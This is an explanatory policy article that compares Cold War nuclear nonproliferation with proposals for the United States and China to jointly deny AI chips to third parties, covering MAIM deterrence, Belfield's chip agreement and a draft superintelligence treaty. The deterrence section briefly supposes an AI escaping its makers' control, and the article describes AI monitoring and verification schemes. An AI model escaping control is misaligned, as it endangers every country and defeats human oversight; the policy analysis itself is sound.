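# US–Soviet nuclear nonproliferation as a model for the United States and China jointly denying AI compute to third parties

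## The nuclear precedent and the AI proposal in outline

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading to countries that do not have them. The United States and the Soviet Union pursued it together for much of the Cold War, while each kept thousands of warheads ready to destroy the other. Its main legal instrument is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Since 2025 several writers on AI policy have suggested that the United States and China could take a similar approach to artificial intelligence. The two countries would keep competing, and might threaten each other's AI projects, but they would cooperate to keep the most powerful computing hardware away from others whom both have reason to fear.

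Supporters of a joint US–Chinese effort to deny AI compute to third parties cite the Cold War as evidence that bitter rivals can police a technology together for decades. Whether this precedent applies depends on what the United States and the Soviet Union did in practice, and on how similar AI chips are to uranium.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (which took the Soviet Union's place), the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to pass nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material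 into bombs. In exchange, these members keep a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards ending the arms race and disarming, though the treaty sets no deadline.

The treaty was weak at first. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, compares the early NPT in the magazine Asterisk to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also stayed out, and some of them had active weapons programmes. Membership reached 91 countries by 1975 and is now 191. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. These four countries and the five recognised powers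 are the world's nine nuclear-armed states.

Safeguards can also miss undeclared weapons work. Under a basic agreement, a government declares its own nuclear material and sites, and inspectors check the declaration. Iraq ran a covert weapons programme alongside its declared activities, and it came to light only around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more data and quicker access, but it binds only the roughly 140 states that have chosen to adopt it. A government can also come close to having a bomb over time without breaking any rules, because the treaty allows countries to make their own nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes.

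The Non-Proliferation Treaty has always depended on other measures. Exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of goods whose export requires safeguards in the receiving country. Washington and Moscow pressured their allies, and the United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. Robichaud thinks these measures may matter less than a worldwide norm against acquiring the bomb, which the vast majority of the treaty's members now regard as having little military or political value. Few governments would say the same of AI, and any attempt to apply the model to AI has to account for that difference.

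The NPT also sets no numerical limit on the arsenals of the five recognized nuclear powers. Specialists call the spread of weapons to new countries "horizontal" proliferation and the growth of existing arsenals "vertical" proliferation. The superpowers were much better at containing the horizontal kind. By Robichaud's count, they were still targeting each other with 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

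### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs a material whose atoms split and set off the splitting of others, fast enough to release enormous energy before the device blows itself apart. In practice that means highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the useful kind. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight, usually by spinning uranium gas through thousands of centrifuges, until the uranium is roughly 90 percent uranium-235. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a reactor has to make it and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. The principles of bomb design became public early, but these plants stayed expensive and hard to hide, and a state without them must get its material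 from someone who has them. The material can also be counted. The IAEA's working threshold, the amount from which it can no longer rule out one bomb, is eight kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form.

### Compute, chips and models

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that computing power plays the same part in AI as fissile material does in nuclear weapons, and proposes treating AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang headed the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

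Compute means the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, by adjusting them as huge quantities of data pass through the model. Running one copy of the finished model takes far less compute. Most of this work happens on specialised chips in large data centres. Researchers commonly measure total compute in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and its growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of that capacity. A single Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips in American data centres, a narrower supply chain than uranium ever had.

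The United States and China together hold most AI compute, but the American share is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of studies by a research group that tracks the industry, 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes for itself. All other countries share a little under a fifth. The gap is widening. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from the same research that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger, around 18 percent, when measured by the number of chips rather than their computing power, because Chinese buyers depend more on less powerful chips.

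Other estimates differ because they cover different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of the world total at the end of 2025, but that figure covers ownership and excludes smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate make up about a third of what China has. Chinese firms can also rent computing power in foreign data centres, which American rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. By all these estimates, China is a distant second, and the two countries together have the great bulk of the world's compute.

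Since 2022 the United States has used export controls, which are government rules on what companies may sell abroad, to restrict sales of the most capable chips for training and running AI models to China and some other countries. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes smugglers getting hundreds of thousands of chips past those rules. A partnership would be awkward because China is the main target of the main existing system of chip denial. The Soviet Union made its own fissile material from the 1940s and did not need American permission to be a nuclear power, whereas China still wants chips that the United States can refuse to sell. American policy is also unsettled. In December 2026 Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them hard, and judged some middle path more likely than either.

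Third parties can also get a capable AI system without the chips needed to train one, by using an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download and run. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall the copies, and users who could never have afforded the training get its benefit for free. There is no good nuclear equivalent, because enriched uranium cannot be copied.

### The proposal and its variants

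In its simplest form, the proposal is that two rivals restrain each other and together deny a technology to all third parties. The denial counts as joint whether the rivals act by formal agreement or merely in parallel. The mutual restraint can take different forms, and the disagreements start with which form it should take.

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence. Each power would expect its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Governments would also track high-end chips, stop smugglers, guard the weights of the strongest models against theft, and press companies to block dangerous uses. Advocates of a treaty would replace the threats with limits that both rivals accept on their own AI development. The Chinese scholar Zheng Lefeng would have the two countries restrict what non-state actors can get without constraining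 each other's AI development. Zheng was replying to the American analyst Kyle Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays from a long-running US–China dialogue.

The nuclear record is closest to a mixture of three approaches. The United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other throughout the Cold War, tried to keep nuclear weapons from other states from the 1960s on, and agreed only late to partial limits on their own forces.

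### Three kinds of third party

"Third parties" covers countries and groups with very little in common, and the precedent may fit one of them and fail for another.

**Allies and middle powers** are countries such as Germany, Japan, Brazil or the Gulf states. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but just two countries largely control the infrastructure (GZERO Media, *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, 2026). The NPT was mostly about allies and middle powers. In 1963, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara gave President Kennedy a list of the likeliest new nuclear powers, which were China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Several of them were under American protection or hoped to be, so Washington had something to offer in return for restraint. The United States has already tried limiting AI chip exports to friendly countries, through a January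 2025 rule that capped exports to most of the world, but the next administration rescinded it within months. By contrast, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies should build AI infrastructure together and pull ahead, which would make allies partners in supply.

**Hostile states** are governments such as North Korea's or Iran's. Joint denial is difficult here because a state that one power sees as a threat may be the other's client state, a weaker country that it arms, funds or protects. China, for example, has a defence treaty with North Korea. Each power would have to act against governments it finds useful. The nuclear regime has failed most clearly with these states, and Robichaud calls the record of sanctions in the hard cases mixed.

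American and Chinese interests overlap most on **non-state actors** such as terrorists, criminal gangs and lone hackers, since neither government gains if one of them makes a pathogen. The NPT was aimed mainly at states, as Zheng explains, and it restrained non-state actors only indirectly, as governments took charge of the material and firms on their own soil over decades. This is more accurate than the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that the treaty united the powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands. Terrorist groups were never going to build enrichment plants. Hackers don't need to build data centres either, because, as Chan points out, they can buy access to frontier models for a few hundred dollars, so denying them chips would accomplish very little.

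Writers often group hostile states and non-state actors as "rogue actors", meaning those that both powers consider too dangerous to have the technology. Using the term this way assumes that Washington and Beijing would agree on who they are.

### The positions and what divides them

Hendrycks and colleagues want deterrence and denial now, without waiting for a treaty. Treaty advocates think threats of sabotage are too unstable to rely on, and want verified limits on chips and frontier training that bind the two powers first and then everyone else. The American government has so far mostly used chip controls against China. Chinese writers in the dialogue with Chan favour work through the United Nations and help for poorer countries, and one of them, Qi Haotian, rejects "technological exclusion". Critics in the countries that would be shut out think the two rich states would be protecting their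 lead in the name of safety. Sceptics of the nuclear analogy, including Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst in the same dialogue, doubt that inspectors could monitor computers as they do reactors, because computers lack a large and distinctive physical footprint.

Much of this quarrel comes down to questions that have evidence behind them:

1. Why did Washington and Moscow cooperate against the spread of the bomb, and does the same motive exist between Washington and Beijing?
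2. How much spread did their cooperation prevent, given that most countries may not have wanted the weapon?
3. Did the Soviet Union, as a co-supplier (a rival able to sell the same goods and so to undercut a ban), keep to the rules when breaking them would have paid?
4. What did the superpowers do when the country seeking a bomb was a friend?
5. Has China enforced the denial regimes it has already voted for at the United Nations?
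6. Can governments find, count and withhold chips as they do fissile material, when the chips have millions of legitimate buyers and the models that come out of them can be copied?
7. Does the threat to sabotage a rival's data centres make that rival a more willing partner in policing everyone else, or a less willing one?
8. What would the excluded countries get in return, and would they accept it?

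## The case for deterring each other and denying rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang explain how two rivals could threaten each other's AI projects and still cooperate against people more reckless than themselves. They reject three other plans. The first would leave AI developers alone, sell chips to anyone who can pay and keep releasing the strongest American models openly, which they think would help both terrorists and adversaries. The second is a voluntary halt once models become dangerous enough. They expect it to collapse because armed forces want those dangerous abilities and neither side could check that the other had stopped. The third is a crash programme by one government to be the first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than human experts at almost every intellectual task. The US–China Economic and Security Review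 Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested such a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites would spot it and China would not wait for it to succeed.

Their own plan combines deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation towards rogue actors, and continued competition in areas like chip manufacturing and drones. Hendrycks drew the Cold War parallel himself on a Washington Times podcast (2025), listing mutual destruction, the denial of fissile material to rogue actors, and the containment of the Soviet Union.

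### Why a bid for dominance would invite sabotage

The argument starts from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks gave an example in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview for the legal site Lawfare. A company with about 200 researchers might suddenly have 100,000 world-class ones, working around the clock at 100 times human speed. A lead of a few months could then become impossible to close. Schmidt made the same point in a speech that June, Fortune (2025) reported. In most contests a rival six months behind can still compete, but here it might never catch up, so it would have to consider bombing the leader's data centres. In a March 2026 talk transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Schmidt said this self-improvement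 was "not happening yet", though people he knew in San Francisco expected it within two or three years.

The authors think a state that starts a recursion endangers its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the result. An AI that escaped its makers' control would endanger every country, including the makers' allies. An AI that stayed obedient could give one government weapons that no other country could counter. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows it could still hit back after an attack, largely from submarines and mobile launchers that the attacker cannot find. An AI that made submarines easy to find, or designed an effective missile defence, would take that assurance away. Promises of good behaviour would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a later defence of the paper, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at his centre, point out that Russia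 would not be reassured by an American promise that its superintelligence was for peaceful use.

Officials who find loss of control far-fetched would still have a reason to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence alone, because the AI might obey the rival. But the argument assumes that a recursion would pay off quickly and that the gains would stay with whoever began it. If progress stayed gradual and leaked across borders, a country a few months behind would have little reason to risk a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, and that governments cannot stake their security on those companies being wrong. That gives governments good reason to be nervous, but it doesn't show that the lead would be decisive. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney splits the reasoning into three claims and reviews the grounds for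 doubting each.

### Why the authors call it the default

A motive for sabotage matters only if the target is vulnerable. The authors describe a series of escalating measures, from spying through covert interference, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Each is harder to hide than the one before and more likely to start a war. They expect the milder measures to be enough and think physical strikes are probably unnecessary.

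Protecting data centres is slow and expensive by comparison. The largest are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily. By one estimate, burying one would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still interfere during construction. A country that tried to bury its data centres would also fall behind competitors that built on the surface.

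Hendrycks and his coauthors treat MAIM as the default, since it requires no treaty, only that governments notice how exposed they all are. But Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing "where the world might be at later", not claiming that Chinese officials currently thought this way. The exposure may well exist already, but a deterrent exists only if each government believes the other would act, and on that point he and his coauthors mostly offer predictions. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival AI projects, and that Chinese analysts are presumably as alert to the stakes as American ones.

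Some Americans now discuss the threat in public. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which a former Obama administration security official urges the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. This shows one side contemplating an attack, but a standoff that both sides recognise would also need something similar from Beijing and some sign that each had taken the other's threat seriously.

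*Superintelligence Strategy* treats mutual deterrence as the default but does not assume it will stay stable without effort. It recommends that rivals make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a minor act for the start of a war, and that they put large data centres far from cities. It also recommends understandings against fortifying data centres, since a state that does so looks as if it is about to make a bid for AI dominance. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that each stayed open to attack. That comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that no treaty is necessary, since mutual nuclear vulnerability lasted partly because two governments negotiated to keep it.

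A credible threat of sabotage gives each side leverage to demand inspections of the other's projects, and inspectors could tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that merely runs consumer chatbots. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, reading code on site and reporting only whether the project complies, so that trade secrets stay protected. They intend the standoff to buy time rather than to last for decades. Hendrycks can imagine superintelligence arriving later on terms that other countries accept, with the benefits clearly shared.

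### Denying what threats cannot reach

Threats work on people who want to survive. Hendrycks uses "rogue actors" to mean terrorists and others who are imprudent, irrational or careless of their own survival. Since nobody can count on changing their intentions, Hendrycks and his coauthors want to limit what rogue actors can do.

He also separates the AI capabilities that would set superpowers against each other from those that give them a common interest. A model with expert-level skill in virology would not tempt a superpower into sabotage, because superpowers have little use for germ weapons. He calls these weapons the "poor man's atom bombs" and says great powers have good reason to keep them scarce. He sees the same reasoning behind the Biological Weapons Convention, the international ban on them. By contrast, an AI that could locate every nuclear submarine would help a superpower far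 more than a terrorist and would give the other superpower a reason to attack.

His definition fits a terrorist cult much better than a government. The proposal would also keep chips from rogue states, but North Korea's rulers, for example, care a great deal about their own survival, so threats may work on them. If so, the case for denying them compute has to rest on something else, such as the harm they could do without provoking a war, and great powers have less reason to agree about that.

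*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that deterrence needs denial because an agreed ladder of escalation is of little use if an extremist faction outside the agreement has a large stock of chips. Like nuclear deterrence, it argues, MAIM works only if dangerous capabilities stay with rational governments. To keep them there, it proposes compute security, information security and AI security.

Compute security means knowing where the advanced AI chips are and keeping them away from rogue actors. The authors justify the focus on chips with a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests, and note that the leading companies spend the vast majority of their money on compute. They borrow from controls on the ingredients of other weapons, including the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, and the Australia Group,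 which does the same for chemical and biological materials. For chips, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that:

- governments keep detailed records of who owns high-end chips, and follow shipments from seller to buyer;
- inspectors visit data centres in person, and tamper-evident cameras watch them around the clock;
- chips carry security features that confirm their location, some of which a firmware update could add without a costly redesign;
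- owners prove that obsolete or broken chips are really out of use, so that nobody can write off a working chip and sell it on;
- authorities enforce export controls harder, with larger penalties.

The measures depend on each other because ownership records need to be verified and location signals are most useful when there are records to compare them with. The system resembles nuclear safeguards, except that each country could do most of the work on its own soil without an international agency.

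However, the correlation between compute and capability matters much less to a small group that obtains a finished model, because running a model takes far less compute than building one. Chip controls could therefore stop such a group from building its own frontier model without stopping it from using someone else's.

Information security is supposed to close that gap by protecting research secrets and, above all, model weights. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* calls for guarding weights like classified intelligence. In his own comments, Hendrycks asks only for security that can stop terrorists and disloyal insiders. He thinks securing laboratories against a superpower would take years and would mean losing many of the Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend. He adds that it would make the standoff less stable, because rivals who cannot see into each other's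 projects will assume the worst. But weights that China can steal are only as safe from terrorists as China's own security makes them, so the plan relies on Beijing to guard American secrets too. Weights that a developer publishes openly can't be guarded at all, which is why the authors object to open release of the most advanced models.

AI security covers the safeguards on the models themselves. The authors compare it to companies that make DNA to order and screen requests for known pathogens. An AI company would likewise detect and refuse dangerous uses of its models, with incentives from governments. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that testing a model for malicious uses takes about a week before release, and that safeguards against the worst biological misuse are fairly easy to add. He thought AI agents acting on a user's behalf might make the trade-off harder. AI security is the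 measure that applies to the hackers Chan worries about, who buy access to frontier models instead of chips. It works as long as the company runs the model on its own servers and can monitor its use.

### Why denial should suit every great power

Hendrycks calls compute security "incentive-compatible", an economics term for an arrangement that each party keeps to out of self-interest. This part of the case matters most to joint denial, but he made the argument in only a few sentences of a commentary he posted with the paper.

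The first claim is that advanced AI could let a small group do damage on a scale that used to require a state, by helping it make a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, where Hendrycks thinks attackers have the advantage. The second is that great powers would be among the victims. This is easy to accept for a pathogen, which could spread beyond the country whose chips went missing, but less obvious for cyberattacks, because a hacker can choose whose power grid to attack.

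Washington and Beijing can deter each other with threats, but neither has much it can threaten a terrorist group with. Each should therefore prefer that a given chip be held by its rival rather than by terrorists. Hendrycks concludes that every great power benefits when the others know where their own chips are. He compares this to the American interest in Russia knowing where its own fissile material is.

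Russia knows its own inventory, so the comparison doesn't require the United States to see it or Russia to trust the United States. History also suggests that the interest in keeping weapons from third parties is real. From 1991, Congress paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union, through what became the Nunn–Lugar programme, because American politicians feared loose warheads more than they feared a Russian government that kept good control of them.

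But a government loses no sales by guarding its own plutonium, whereas chips are commercial products. Keeping them from third parties means turning down customers and, in some cases, refusing a friendly government. A supplier might share all the fears Hendrycks describes about terrorists and still sell to a state that Washington calls rogue. His argument is therefore strongest on theft and smuggling to terrorist groups, and it gets weaker as more groups and states are added to the list.

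In the interview, Kevin Frazier put a harder version of this to Hendrycks, suggesting that China might let a non-state group have advanced AI to cause havoc in the Middle East and draw the United States into a war there. Hendrycks replied that he could see no such incentive for biological capabilities. For others he allowed that it "could depend", but he thought it would be imprudent because advanced capabilities come bundled together, and a government could not easily hand over the useful ones without the dangerous ones. This is a reasonable point about giving away a general-purpose model, but it doesn't cover a government that keeps the model and passes on only its output, such as a finished hacking tool.

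Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish keeping compute from terrorists and rogue states, which is their subject, from keeping it from powerful states, which Hendrycks calls worth considering but does not pursue. The incentive argument supports only the first, because China has no interest in helping the United States deny chips to China.

Denying chips to rogue actors is hard to separate in practice from denying them to China, since ownership records, location checks and tougher penalties would work just as well against a Chinese buyer as against a terrorist. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short popular version of the strategy published in Time, calls for stronger export controls to keep compute from "dangerous people" but does not separate the two purposes any further. Hendrycks also regards chips as America's main advantage over China, and he and his co-authors criticise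 those who would sell them to adversaries. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder whether the strategy treats China as a rival to be deterred or as one of the actors to be denied chips.

### How the argument changed after March 2025

Hendrycks and Khoja published a reply to critics in September 2025 that kept the core of the case but adjusted the claims about deterrence in several places.

The most important change concerns the nuclear analogy. Mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation after a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja now stress that MAIM is preemption, because a state would disable a threatening project before it succeeded. States therefore don't need arsenals that can survive a first strike, and a saboteur can remain anonymous. The popular version in Time still warned that a destabilising project would "provoke retaliation", and Hendrycks had already told Frazier that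 he chose the acronym largely to allude to mutual assured destruction. He and Khoja prefer the example of American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which is a strange choice for a theory about equals, since Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. Washington and Moscow never bombed each other's weapons plants, so on this account the deterrence half of the plan has moved some distance from its Cold War precedent.

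Hendrycks and Khoja also lowered the standard of success, arguing that the threat of sabotage would be useful even if it did not stop a government from trying to build superintelligence. Some critics had objected that a determined government would not be deterred, because sabotage would leave it about as badly off as giving up the project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such a government would still have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking sabotage. If it pressed on, its rivals would at least learn how determined it was.

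They name one of those lines, AI systems carrying out AI research fully autonomously and on a large scale. They think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for a rival to respond. They accept that other lines may stay vague, and note that American generals have never specified exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit.

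The tone towards agreements is also warmer. In March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a negotiated halt as toothless without force behind it. By September Hendrycks and Khoja described threats, transparency and verification as "scaffolding" for agreements that governments could enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues had already hoped for something like this in March, so the emphasis has changed more than the position. The September essay covers only deterrence, and the case for denying rogue actors still rests on the March paper. On limits between the great powers, Hendrycks and Khoja now differ from treaty advocates largely over sequence, since they expect governments to accept inspectors only after coming to fear sabotage.

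## The case for a treaty on chips and frontier AI

Treaty advocates would write down obligations without waiting for governments to fear sabotage. They agree with Hendrycks and his co-authors that chips should be controlled, but disagree among themselves about whom a treaty should restrain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes rules about who may buy chips and leaves the leading countries free to train bigger models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would stop the United States and China from doing so too. Belfield's plan is closer to the NPT in this respect, since the NPT did not cap the superpowers' arsenals.

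### A suppliers' agreement without China

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the NPT, which bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to countries without IAEA safeguards. Members of the new agreement would likewise refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips, or the very advanced equipment for making them, to any state that fails the tests of a new inspection agency.

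Only a few governments would need to sign. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea host the companies that dominate the supply chain, and many steps have only one to three such companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield expects China to stay outside the treaty because of Western fears of espionage and its dispute with Washington over export controls.

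The inspectors would belong to an International AI Agency, which Belfield would build from the government institutes that already test AI models. To pass inspection, a country would need a frontier AI law requiring companies to notify the government before any training run above a set size, assess its risks, protect the weights from theft and let outsiders test the result. Regulators measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps of the computation, and several have set 10^26 as the threshold for extra scrutiny.

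The agency's checks would get stricter over the years. It would start by comparing what companies publish with their governments' rules and with the findings of independent testers. Later it would use cryptographic methods to check remotely how companies use their chips without learning what the chips compute. Eventually auditors might visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen chips for tampering. Belfield expects the process to be slow, since the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model for inspections. The agency would not cap AI development and, like the IAEA, would promote the technology as well as police it.

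A country that failed or refused the tests could not build up a large stock of the newest chips. Sales could resume once it complied. Stockpiling chips beforehand would not help for long, because they become outdated within a few years or even months. Belfield particularly wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract AI developers by not regulating them. The restriction would cover less than one percent of high-end chips.

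Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling and annoy big buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and might antagonise China further. On China, Belfield replies that existing controls already cut it off, whereas the agreement would offer a way back. That's true on paper, but Beijing would have to submit to an inspectorate set up by US allies. Belfield also judged smuggling "relatively small and insignificant", which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's later estimate that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute.

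Despite the NPT label, this is denial by one camp. Its closest Cold War precedent is CoCom, the committee through which Western governments kept sensitive goods, including semiconductors, from the communist bloc. CoCom shows that allies can coordinate export controls for decades, but it offers little evidence about whether rivals can.

### A ceiling for everyone, with two governments in charge

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles and would be jointly controlled by the United States and China.

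The drafters justify joint denial differently from Hendrycks. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. So the two powers cannot limit themselves for long unless they also limit everyone else. On this view, a well-run middle power with enough chips is as much of a problem as a rogue state, because superintelligence would be dangerous whoever built it.

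Scher and colleagues put the same limits on every member, including the two in charge:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, took about three times that.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods from an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
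- Developers may keep using their existing models, but may not put more than 10^23 FLOP into training them further.

The treaty would require every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. The 16-chip threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so the forbidden run would be impractical on a small undeclared cluster. Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, since better algorithms would let developers build stronger models under the same ceiling.

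States that stayed out would lose much more than under Belfield's agreement. Members would normally refuse them AI chips and the equipment to make them, and would need authorisation to sell them any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including smartphone processors. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power in members' data centres, though the drafters note that members could end this too.

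If a country still pursued superintelligence, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", meaning cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes. That member would have to publish its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The same rules would apply to members that cheat. These actions closely resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks expects under MAIM, but the treaty would set a procedure for them.

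The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus. Only the Council could approve surprise inspections or formally find that a member had broken the rules. As the treaty is written, either power could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself, a veto smaller members would not have. Both powers could run independent verification efforts and would receive all the information the treaty's technical body collects, so in practice they would enforce the treaty against each other through their intelligence services and the threat of Protective Actions.

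The drafters do not expect governments to sign this soon. They suggest starting with a joint declaration and a pledge not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and later adding advance notice of large training runs. The ceiling and the export ban would come into force together. Washington and Moscow instead agreed in 1968 to deny the bomb to others, and did not limit their own missiles until 1972.

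### What the drafters took from the NPT

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for the articles of their draft treaty. Their preamble follows the NPT's in describing a common danger and promising to share the safe uses of the technology. Article I, the basic pledge, starts from the NPT's Article I, and the export ban in Article VI draws on the NPT's rules about transfers. Article VII, on monitoring how members use their chips, works like nuclear safeguards, which let a country keep dangerous equipment if inspectors can see how it is used. They also borrow a workaround for Taiwan, which is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

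The drafters depart from the NPT where they think it is too weak. The nuclear powers promised not to help other countries get the bomb. Members of the new treaty would have to withhold help with superintelligence and also assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop anyone else from building it. The NPT survived four countries getting the bomb outside it, but the drafters think even one superintelligence would be too many.

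Leaving would also be harder than leaving the NPT. An NPT member can withdraw with three months' notice. Under this treaty, a state would have to give twelve months' notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other members could still attack its AI projects afterwards.

The drafters had to look outside the NPT for precedents for a ceiling on the leading powers. They cite the 1974 limit on the size of underground nuclear tests, the START treaty of 1991, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its signatories scrap dozens of warships. The Chemical Weapons Convention is arguably a better model for the whole design than the NPT, because it bans the weapons for strong and weak states alike and provides for surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues write that precedents show governments can set up such arrangements, but not that the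 arrangements will work.

| | NPT | MAIM with denial | Secure Chips Agreement | Draft superintelligence agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cap on the US and China** | None, only a promise to negotiate disarmament | No agreed ceiling; fear of sabotage restrains each side | None; China probably outside | Same training ceiling as everyone else |
| **Who is denied** | Every country without a bomb before 1967 | Terrorists and rogue states | States that fail the agency's tests, probably including China | All non-members |
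| **What is controlled** | Weapons, fissile material and the equipment to make it | AI chips and model weights | The newest AI chips and the equipment to make them | Chips, chipmaking equipment, training runs and some research |
| **Who verifies** | The IAEA | Mostly each government at home, with rivals spying | A new International AI Agency | A technical body, plus American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services |
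| **What happens to violators** | Possible referral to the UN Security Council | Sabotage for bids for dominance, penalties for smugglers | No chips until they comply | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes |

### How long a treaty should last

The draft has no end date, but the proposal is to lift the limits once researchers have several years' record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and governments have strong controls on misuse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews the exit clauses of a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies conditions for ending the treaty once it has succeeded. The clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early. This is a poor fit for AI, because the signatories would want the benefits of further development once it was safe.

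Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A fixed end date alone would be risky because companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing to race ahead.

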